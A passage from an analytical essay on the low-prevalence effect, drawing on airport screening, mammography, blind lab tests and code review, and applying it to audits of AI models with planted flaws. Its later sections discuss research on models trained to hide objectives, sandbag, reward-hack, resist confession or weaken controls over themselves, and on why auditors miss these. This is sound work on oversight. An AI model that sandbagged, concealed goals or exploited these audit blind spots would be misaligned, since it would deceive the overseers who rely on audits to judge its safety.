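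The score also doesn't measure false alarms. A screener can raise it by searching better or by rejecting more bags on weak evidence, and a rule that retrains people only for low hit rates encourages both. To tell which has happened, an airport would have to compare each screener's hit rate with the share of ordinary bags that the screener rejects. Chance affects the score too. If a screener finds 88% of 50 projected threats, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way.

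Projected threats are better suited to comparing screeners. Screeners who do well on them also tend to do well on a separate certification test, according to research cited by Riz à Porta and colleagues. Unrealistic images can make everyone's score too high without changing their ranking, though they might favour screeners who are good at spotting fakes.

#### Plants change the prevalence they are meant to measure

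Planting raises prevalence, so a hit rate measured with planted targets strictly applies only while planting continues. The difference matters little when there are few plants, but the measurement is then imprecise. Consider a clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year, 40 of which show cancer, and finds about 70% of the cancers. To measure that hit rate to within ten percentage points, it needs about 80 planted cancers, which triples prevalence from 0.4% to 1.2%. To get within five points, it needs about 320, which raises prevalence to 3.5%. Measuring each radiologist separately would take several times as many.

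The insertion study of mammography planted 50 cancers, which raised prevalence only to about 1% but left a margin of error of about 13 points around the 30% miss rate. Planting more would have narrowed the margin, but the higher prevalence would probably have made the measured miss rate too low.

An airport that projects threats permanently, by contrast, measures its screeners at the usual prevalence, because the planted threats are part of their normal work. If it switched the system off, the old scores would no longer apply.

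### Covert tests at US airports

Covert testers pose as ordinary passengers and try to carry fake weapons through a checkpoint. Screeners have often done badly on these tests. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2007, USA Today reported that screeners in earlier tests had missed about 75% of simulated bombs and bomb parts at Los Angeles, 60% at Chicago O'Hare and 20% at San Francisco.

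Covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray search of bags, so rarity alone can't explain why screeners caught only 4% of covert weapons in 2015 while those at the European airport found 88% of projected threats. Some covert testers hid the fake weapons on their bodies, where a person looking at X-rays of bags had no chance of finding them. In one of the 2015 tests, an investigator set off an alarm, and an officer still failed to find the fake explosive taped to his back during a pat-down, despite this strong hint that something was there.

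The testers also knew how checkpoints work and could look for weak points. Their success shows what a well-informed attacker might achieve, but it doesn't measure how often screeners miss a typical weapon. The two results come from different countries, years and machines as well.

Another reason prevalence can't account for much of such a gap is that US airports use threat image projection too. When it is running, a screener sees projected guns and a covert tester's gun in the same stream of bags, so the overall frequency of apparent threats is the same for both. If the screener finds most of the projected guns but misses the covert one, the cause must be something else, perhaps how well the tester hid it or how little it resembled the stored pictures. Rarity could still contribute if the software seldom projects that kind of weapon, or at parts of the checkpoint where nobody plants pictures,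 such as the pat-down.

The 2007 figures support the same conclusion. The miss rate at Los Angeles was almost four times the rate at San Francisco, even though real bombs were extremely rare at all three airports, so working practices or the tests themselves must have differed. Covert tests are good evidence that checkpoints can fail badly, but we can't learn much from them about the low-prevalence effect.

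### Laboratories that don't know which samples are tests

Laboratories that analyse drugs or crime evidence regularly take proficiency tests. In an open test, the laboratory knows that the samples are a test, whereas in a blind test the samples are disguised as ordinary work.

In 1985, Hugh Hansen, Samuel Caudill and Joe Boone reported a study for the US Centers for Disease Control that compared how laboratories handled known test samples and samples they believed were routine. *Crisis in Drug Testing* covered 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics, which treat people addicted to opioids. The clinics sent in prepared samples as though they came from patients. On these samples, the laboratories' miss rates ranged from 11 to 94% for barbiturates, from 5 to 100% for morphine and from 0 to 33% for methadone. Hansen and his colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater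 care with samples they knew to be tests.

Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole problem. Laboratories should have expected to find methadone in most samples from a methadone clinic, yet some still missed up to a third of it. Many couldn't detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts specified, which is a failure of method or effort rather than of expectation. A laboratory that knows it is being tested can also assign its best analyst or run the sample twice, which it is unlikely to do for every routine sample.

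Expectation may have played some part, though. One laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples that contained none, whereas no laboratory's false-positive rate for cocaine exceeded 6%. People who expect a target in nearly every case make this kind of error. We can't be sure that expectation was the reason, because the chemical tests for the two drugs differed and may have had different faults.

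Blind testing is harder to arrange for crime laboratories, since a convincing fake needs a plausible case file and packaging as well as a sample. The Houston Forensic Science Center introduced it in 2015, in addition to the open tests it needs for accreditation. Its quality staff prepare samples with known answers and submit them as if they were police cases. The programme grew to cover firearms, fingerprints, drugs, DNA and digital evidence. Callan Hundl and colleagues reported in 2020 that the centre had submitted 973 blind samples by the end of 2018 and completed 901. Analysts had identified 51 of the submitted samples, about 5%, as tests.

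That figure isn't comparable with the much higher 34% of projected threats that looked unrealistic to screeners. The screeners knew that every image they rated was a projection and were looking for flaws, whereas Houston's analysts had to become suspicious on their own. Some analysts may also have had suspicions they didn't report. Still, the programme shows that a laboratory can keep hundreds of tests hidden from people who know such tests exist.

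Blind samples pass through the same hands as real evidence, so they also test the steps before and after the analysis, which open tests often leave out. A mislabelled container or a mistake in the final report counts as a failure, as it would in a real case. Houston's programme doesn't measure how much open tests overstate a laboratory's performance. That would require sending equally difficult samples to the same analysts both openly and blind.

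### Separating the effect of being tested from the effect of prevalence

An open test usually differs from routine work in two ways at once. People know that somebody is checking them, and they meet far more targets than usual. Either difference can raise the hit rate, and the evidence in earlier sections and this one comes from four different combinations:

| | Targets rare | Targets common |
|---|---|---|
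| People know it is a test | Laboratory searches at 1 or 2% prevalence | Laboratory searches at 50% prevalence, and most test sets for radiologists |
| People think it is ordinary work | A few cancers slipped into a screening clinic | Prepared samples sent to a laboratory among many real positives |

Along each row of the table, prevalence changes but whether people know they are being tested does not. Most psychology experiments make this comparison, which is why they can attribute the extra misses to rarity. Moving down a column changes whether people know about the test while prevalence stays the same. The comparison of mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory changed both, from rare targets in ordinary work to common ones in a known test, so its 18-point gap combines the two effects.

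Being watched seems to affect how many targets people find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions an experiment by Miyazaki in which people found more targets overall when a camera recorded them, but still missed a larger share when targets were rare. If the same holds at work, a supervisor who watches a screener search ordinary bags will overestimate the usual hit rate, even though targets are as rare as usual.

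The two effects should also change false alarms differently. When prevalence rises, people mostly become more willing to say "present", so hits and false alarms increase together. When someone takes more care because of a test, hits can rise while false alarms stay level or fall, as they might for an analyst who runs a doubtful sample twice. But in a search that people can end whenever they like, taking more care may just mean looking at more objects, which also adds false alarms. The pattern can therefore suggest which effect is present, but it can't replace an experiment that varies the two separately.

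A workplace could run such an experiment with the targets it already plants. It would tell a randomly chosen half of its checkers that the next week's work was a test, and keep the number and type of planted targets the same for both halves. Any difference between the halves would come from the announcement. To measure the effect of prevalence, it would vary the number of planted targets between groups and announce nothing.

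The wording of the announcement would matter. From "We are testing you this week", people learn only that somebody will count their mistakes, while from "There is a weapon in one of these bags" they also learn that they would be wrong to finish without finding anything. Students who believed that every display contained a target searched for several seconds longer before giving up. People in an open test with a guaranteed target know both things, so in a blind test, even at the same prevalence, they would have one less reason to keep looking.

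## What audits of AI systems with planted flaws can and cannot show

Auditors examine AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviour, such as a chatbot flattering its users or performing badly on purpose during tests. To measure how good the auditors are, researchers train a flaw into a system and ask them to find it. The auditors often know that there is a flaw, which makes the exercise an open test at a prevalence of 100%. They may therefore accept weaker evidence and search for longer than they would if the system might be sound. Their success would then overstate what they would find in a real audit.

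### What certainty does to an ideal auditor

According to the formulas for an ideal searcher, when misses and false alarms are equally bad, an auditor who gives a system a 10% chance of being flawed needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to call it flawed. This means the evidence must be nine times as likely if the system is flawed as if it isn't. For an auditor who is already certain that the system is flawed, the required ratio is zero, so they would call it flawed without any evidence.

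Auditors who are certain that a system has a flaw also lack the usual reason to stop searching, which is that a flaw seems less likely the longer they search without finding one. In the stopping model that Fanshawe applied to radiologists, an auditor who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a flaw would lower that estimate to about 5% after searching half of the possible places without success. An auditor who starts at 100% would stay there as long as any places remained to search, though they might still run out of time.

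The auditor's task is also different, because an auditor who knows there is a flaw only has to work out which flaw it is. This resembles similarity search, where the low-prevalence effect returned once people also had to judge whether the object they had picked was a target. In a real audit, the auditor has to judge whether the most suspicious thing in the system is actually a flaw, and an exercise with a guaranteed flaw doesn't test that judgement.

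An audit exercise in which every system has a planted flaw can't produce a false-alarm rate, because there are no clean systems, so we can't calculate d′ or c. Suppose two auditors each find 80% of the planted flaws. If one would also flag 5% of clean systems as flawed, that auditor's d′ is about 2.5. If the other would flag 60% of them, d′ is about 0.6. Both get the same score in the exercise, even though the second auditor is nearly useless.

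### Exercises in which every system is flawed

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), describes an exercise that several later ones built on. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective related to "reward hacking", which means getting high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Three of four teams of human auditors identified the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The exercise also can't show how often the same teams would have reported a problem in an ordinary model.

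Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its own next step. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

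Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent that "there IS a specific quirk" and asked it to keep searching even if it was certain it had found the quirk, and to keep candidates it was less sure of. The agent worked until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then submitted up to ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. In the two-threshold model, these rules lower the criterion and stop the agent from giving up early.

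Even so, the agent succeeded in just 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Knowing that a flaw exists apparently does little to help an auditor who doesn't know where to look.

The training method strongly affected how easily the agent found the behaviours. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The hit rate for one kind of planted flaw may therefore not predict the hit rate for another, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind could create false confidence. They also say that their narrow training may make the flaws easier to find than problems that emerge more diffusely. They don't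 list the agent's certainty among the limitations.

Leaving out clean models is reasonable up to a point, because *AuditBench* is mainly meant to compare tools, and the agent was equally certain that a flaw existed whichever tool it used. But the comparison could still favour the wrong tools. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and models often responded by admitting to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. If the test had included clean models, false confessions could also have led the agent to report flaws in them, an error *AuditBench* can't count. Another tool might produce nearly as many false leads and still rank well because it also uncovers the real flaw.

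### Exercises that include clean systems

A model is *sandbagging* when it hides its abilities by underperforming on tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a game about detecting this, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the first team had trained the models.

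After 160 person-hours, the auditors were wrong about four of the five models. They caught one sandbagger, but they cleared the other and accused all three clean models. In a second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and were allowed to train the models further, which can bring out hidden abilities. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one of the clean models, but they dropped their accusation against the sandbagger they had caught earlier.

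A test without clean systems cannot reveal false alarms. In one false alarm from the study by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors gave a clean model a 95% chance of sandbagging. It was a copy of a small model they already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors had expected a more capable model, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. Taylor and colleagues say this highlights the role of priors.

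The scoring rules also influenced the answers. To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and every clean model no more than 50%. In the second phase, they gave one clean model and one sandbagger 49% each. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to improve their chances of winning. The stated probabilities may therefore differ from what the auditors believed.

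The false-alarm rate was probably higher than it would be with ordinary clean models, because the first team had given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to two of the three models to mislead the auditors. In a practice game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the three clean models. The auditors learned these results before the main game, so they may have started it expecting sandbaggers to be common. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from ten models and a single team of auditors.

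An AI agent can carry out far more audits than a human team. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied fine-tuning, in which customers train a company's model further on their own data. This training was meant to defeat the model's safeguards in eight of their 13 models. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues stress that false alarms matter in their task because nobody knows beforehand whether a model is harmful, whereas the model in the game by Marks and colleagues was always misaligned.

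With a full set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is one false alarm in 100 audits of clean models. If the cutoff allows no false alarms, the detection rate with the same tools falls to 6.2%, so the difference depends on a high score in a single clean audit. With a smaller set of tools, the agent detected 45.3% of the harmful models without any false alarms and had a larger area under the ROC curve (0.865 instead of 0.811). Which set of tools is better therefore depends on how many false alarms a company will accept.

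Researchers also can't guarantee that a system is free of flaws, even though they can guarantee that it contains a particular one. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the agent's errors to real weaknesses that ordinary fine-tuning had accidentally introduced. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their base model may have had problems of its own, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit.

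| Exercise | Flawed systems | What the auditors were looking for | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 of 1 | A hidden objective in a model that always had one | 3 of 4 teams | Not measurable |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 of 56 | A flaw they knew existed | 35.5% of attempts with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measurable |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 of 5 | Sandbagging that a model might not have | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
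| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 2 of 5 | Sandbagging that a model might not have | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Egler and colleagues | 8 of 13 | Harmful training that a model might not have had | 56.2% of attempts | 1% of attempts |

We can't estimate the effect of certainty by comparing the rows of this table, because the auditors, flaws and tools all differed. Flaws were also common in every exercise. The lowest prevalence was 40%, much higher than in the searches where people miss the most.

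### Code reviewers who know what to look for

The nearest evidence about people comes from code review, in which developers read a change to a program before it goes into use. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, the same 160-line change with two planted security flaws. One flaw could write passwords into an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. The experimenters gave 33 people no special instructions. They told the rest about their interest in security problems and also gave some of them a checklist.

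Without security instructions, 3% of reviewers found the error-log flaw and 21% found the outdated method. With instructions but no checklist, 46% found the error-log flaw and 61% found the outdated method. Adding a checklist made no significant difference. Across both flaws and all the instructed groups, the hit rate rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues used the odds ratio when they said that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw.

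The instructed reviewers were told what kind of flaw to look for, but not that there was one. The instruction may have worked mainly by directing their attention, since many uninstructed reviewers said they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure of the code. All the reviewers had flawed code, so the experiment, like an audit with a guaranteed flaw, lacks a false-alarm rate that would show whether the instructed reviewers also objected to more harmless code.

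An earlier experiment came closer to testing what happens when reviewers know a flaw has been planted. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed a code change with one security flaw, and 80 of them missed it. The experimenters then announced that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Twenty of the 80 then found it, which raised the overall hit rate from 45% to 59%.

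A few of these 20 said they had noticed the problem the first time but had not been confident enough to report it. A lower criterion would prevent this kind of miss. More of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. However, the experiment had no control group that looked again without a warning, and a second look alone might have uncovered some of the flaws. The reviewers had also answered a series of questions about security by then, so the 14-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of certainty.

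The warning helped much more with a familiar flaw. About half the reviewers saw a code change that was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone inserts commands into a database query. The others saw a change that failed to reject negative numbers. Among reviewers who had missed their flaw at first, 46% found the SQL injection flaw after the warning, compared with 13% for the negative-number flaw. An audit in which the auditors know there is a flaw may therefore exaggerate performance most for problems they can recognise but don't normally think to look for.

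Someone who knows that there is one flaw may also stop searching too early, after finding anything that fits the description. The code also contained an ordinary programming bug, and eight of the explanations for missing the less familiar flaw were that the reviewer had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. The instruction in *AuditBench* to keep searching guards against this, but a human auditor in a similar test might not be given one.

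### How far the comparison with visual search holds

An audit is one long investigation, but most of the evidence for the low-prevalence effect comes from hundreds of quick decisions. Auditors in the first phase of the sandbagging game had an average of 32 person-hours for each model, while a baggage screener spends a few seconds on each image. A hasty key press can't explain why an auditor with that much time misses a flaw. The decision to stop searching still matters, though, because nobody can try every possible input to a language model.

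A long audit also contains many small searches. Telling auditors that a system has a flaw raises the prevalence of flawed systems to 100%, but signs of the flaw can still be rare within the system. For example, one of the two sandbagging models underperformed on only one of the tests in the game, so most of its output looked normal. An auditor who reads page after page of normal output might become less careful, even knowing that the system has a flaw.

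Auditors of real systems may also get little feedback about what they missed. In visual search, withholding feedback often weakens the low-prevalence effect, and can reverse it when the target category is vague. "Concerning behaviour" is a vague category, so an auditor who examines many systems without flaws and never learns whether any report was right could start to report trivial oddities. Real audits would then produce more false alarms than expected from the planted-flaw test, but not necessarily more misses.

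Auditors may try harder when the stakes are real, since missing a planted flaw harms nobody. This could be one reason some radiologists did better with patients than in the laboratory. However, a false alarm in a real audit may delay a product or damage the auditor's reputation, while a wrong guess in *AuditBench* carries no penalty as long as one of the auditor's ten guesses is right. Higher stakes could make an auditor search more thoroughly but also demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, so their overall effect on the hit rate is unclear.

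Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, and they think such models may be harder to detect than ones that learn to sandbag by accident. This could offset the auditor's advantage of knowing that a flaw exists. In *AuditBench*, the gap between the easiest and hardest groups of models was 29 percentage points, so the choice of flaw could easily matter more than what the auditor knows.

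These objections give more reason to doubt how much the audits overstate the hit rate than whether they overstate it. Students who expected a target in every display searched for longer, and auditors probably do something similar. But none of these exercises tested comparable auditors on the same systems with and without a guarantee that there was a flaw, so the guarantee could add two percentage points to the hit rate or 30.

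### Whether AI auditors show the effect

There seems to be no direct test of the low-prevalence effect in AI auditors. Such a test would vary how often systems are flawed, or how often the auditor is led to expect a flaw, and measure the change in hits and false alarms. Until someone runs one, we can't assume that AI auditors miss more flaws when flaws are rare.

Telling an AI agent that a system is guaranteed to contain a flaw could influence the agent more than it would influence a person. In several visual search experiments, announced odds influenced people less than experience did. A screener learns from experience that weapons are rare, but an AI agent that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones can't learn from experience how common flaws are. It may have acquired an expectation in training, but otherwise it has only its instructions.

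Instructions can change what AI models report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models reported the second finding nearly every time when told to report all significant findings, but between 8% and 53% of the time, depending on the model, when told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule. In a smaller follow-up with 24 cases, a separate AI reviewer with open-ended instructions identified every finding the first model had omitted.

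This resembles the code-review result, where people found more security flaws after someone mentioned security. It suggests that an agent told to find one particular kind of flaw might omit a more serious problem of another kind that it would have reported if asked a broader question. However, the models may have left out the second finding because they took the request literally. The result also isn't evidence about prevalence, because Shin varied the task and not how often dangerous findings occurred.

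AI models can also answer "absent" after surprisingly little reasoning. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested models that can process images on classic visual search tasks, using the number of reasoning tokens before each answer as a substitute for response time. When the models searched for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, their errors were mostly misses. Each additional item slows people much more when the target is absent than when it is present, but GPT-5.5 used about five extra tokens per item when the target was present and three when it was absent.

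That looks like an early decision to quit, but it wasn't consistent. When all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 more tokens for each added item on displays without a target and 3.8 more on displays with one, which is the human pattern. Targets appeared in half of the displays in both tasks, and each display was a separate request, so the models couldn't have learned to expect rare targets. The experiment shows that the effort an AI model puts into ruling out a target depends on the task, but it didn't test whether rarity reduces that effort.

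*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) comes closer to addressing rarity but also leaves the question open. It tested whether AI judges could detect hidden intentions, such as political framing, in the output of language models. Half of the examples contained a hidden intention. The paper used Bayes' rule to calculate results at lower prevalence and found that the share of alarms that were correct fell sharply at 5%. The same arithmetic applies to smoke detectors. The calculation assumes that the judges' hit and false-alarm rates don't change with prevalence, which a test of the low-prevalence effect would have to check. The judges also missed many cases when they didn't know which kind of intention to look for.

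AI agents would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could have the same agent audit flawed models and copies without the planted flaw. They could run each audit with and without the sentence telling the agent that there is a flaw, and keep everything else the same. Unlike people, the agent could repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer.

### What a clean audit leaves behind

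Audits of real systems have no list of actual flaws to check the results against. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated audits in which a developer gave its own model opportunities to weaken controls over itself. It gives the share of audits in which an AI judge flagged a clear violation. A low share is reassuring only if the audits would have exposed a dangerous tendency, so we need to know the auditor's hit rate to interpret that share.

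Suppose a system has a probability p of containing a flaw before the audit, and the auditor has a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f. The auditor passes a flawed system with probability p(1 − h) and a sound one with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that a system is flawed even though the auditor found nothing is therefore

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

None of the AI exercises provides reliable hit and false-alarm rates for both an open test and real work, so we use the rates from the mammography study of planted cancers. They are only an illustration, and there is no evidence that AI auditors have the same rates. The radiologists had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 27% in the laboratory, compared with 70% and 20% in the clinic.

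If 100 of 1,000 systems are flawed, an auditor with the laboratory rates passes 12 flawed systems and 657 sound ones, so 1.8% of the systems that pass are flawed. With the clinical rates, the auditor passes 30 flawed systems and 720 sound ones, and the figure is 4.0%. Someone who relied on the test result would therefore underestimate the remaining risk by more than half. The gap is similar in relative terms when flaws are rarer, but smaller when they are very common:

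| Chance of a flaw before the audit | After a clean audit, with laboratory rates | After a clean audit, with clinical rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 14% | 27% |

The chance that a system was flawed before the audit matters at least as much as the auditor's skill, and a test with planted flaws can't measure that chance. If a company believes 1% of its systems are flawed and a critic believes 50% are, they can accept the same audit result and still disagree about whether the audited system is safe enough to release.

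When a test has no clean systems, the false-alarm rate f is unknown, but setting f to zero in the formula gives the minimum remaining risk. With a prior of 10% and the 58.0% hit rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, at least 4.5% of the systems that pass would be flawed. With the 35.5% hit rate for chat alone, the minimum is 6.7%, so a clean audit would remove at most about a third of the original risk. If the auditors' certainty that a flaw was present inflated these hit rates, the true minimum is higher. An agent that followed the *AuditBench* instructions might also submit several guesses about every sound system, and so hardly ever produce a clean audit.

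A second audit reduces the risk further only if it can catch what the first one missed. With the clinical rates, two clean audits would lower a 10% risk to about 1.5% if their errors were independent, but the same auditor using the same method is likely to repeat its mistakes. In *AuditBench*, the agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. After one clean audit for this bias by chat alone, a second would add almost no evidence that the bias was absent, while a clean audit with either of the other tools would add strong evidence.
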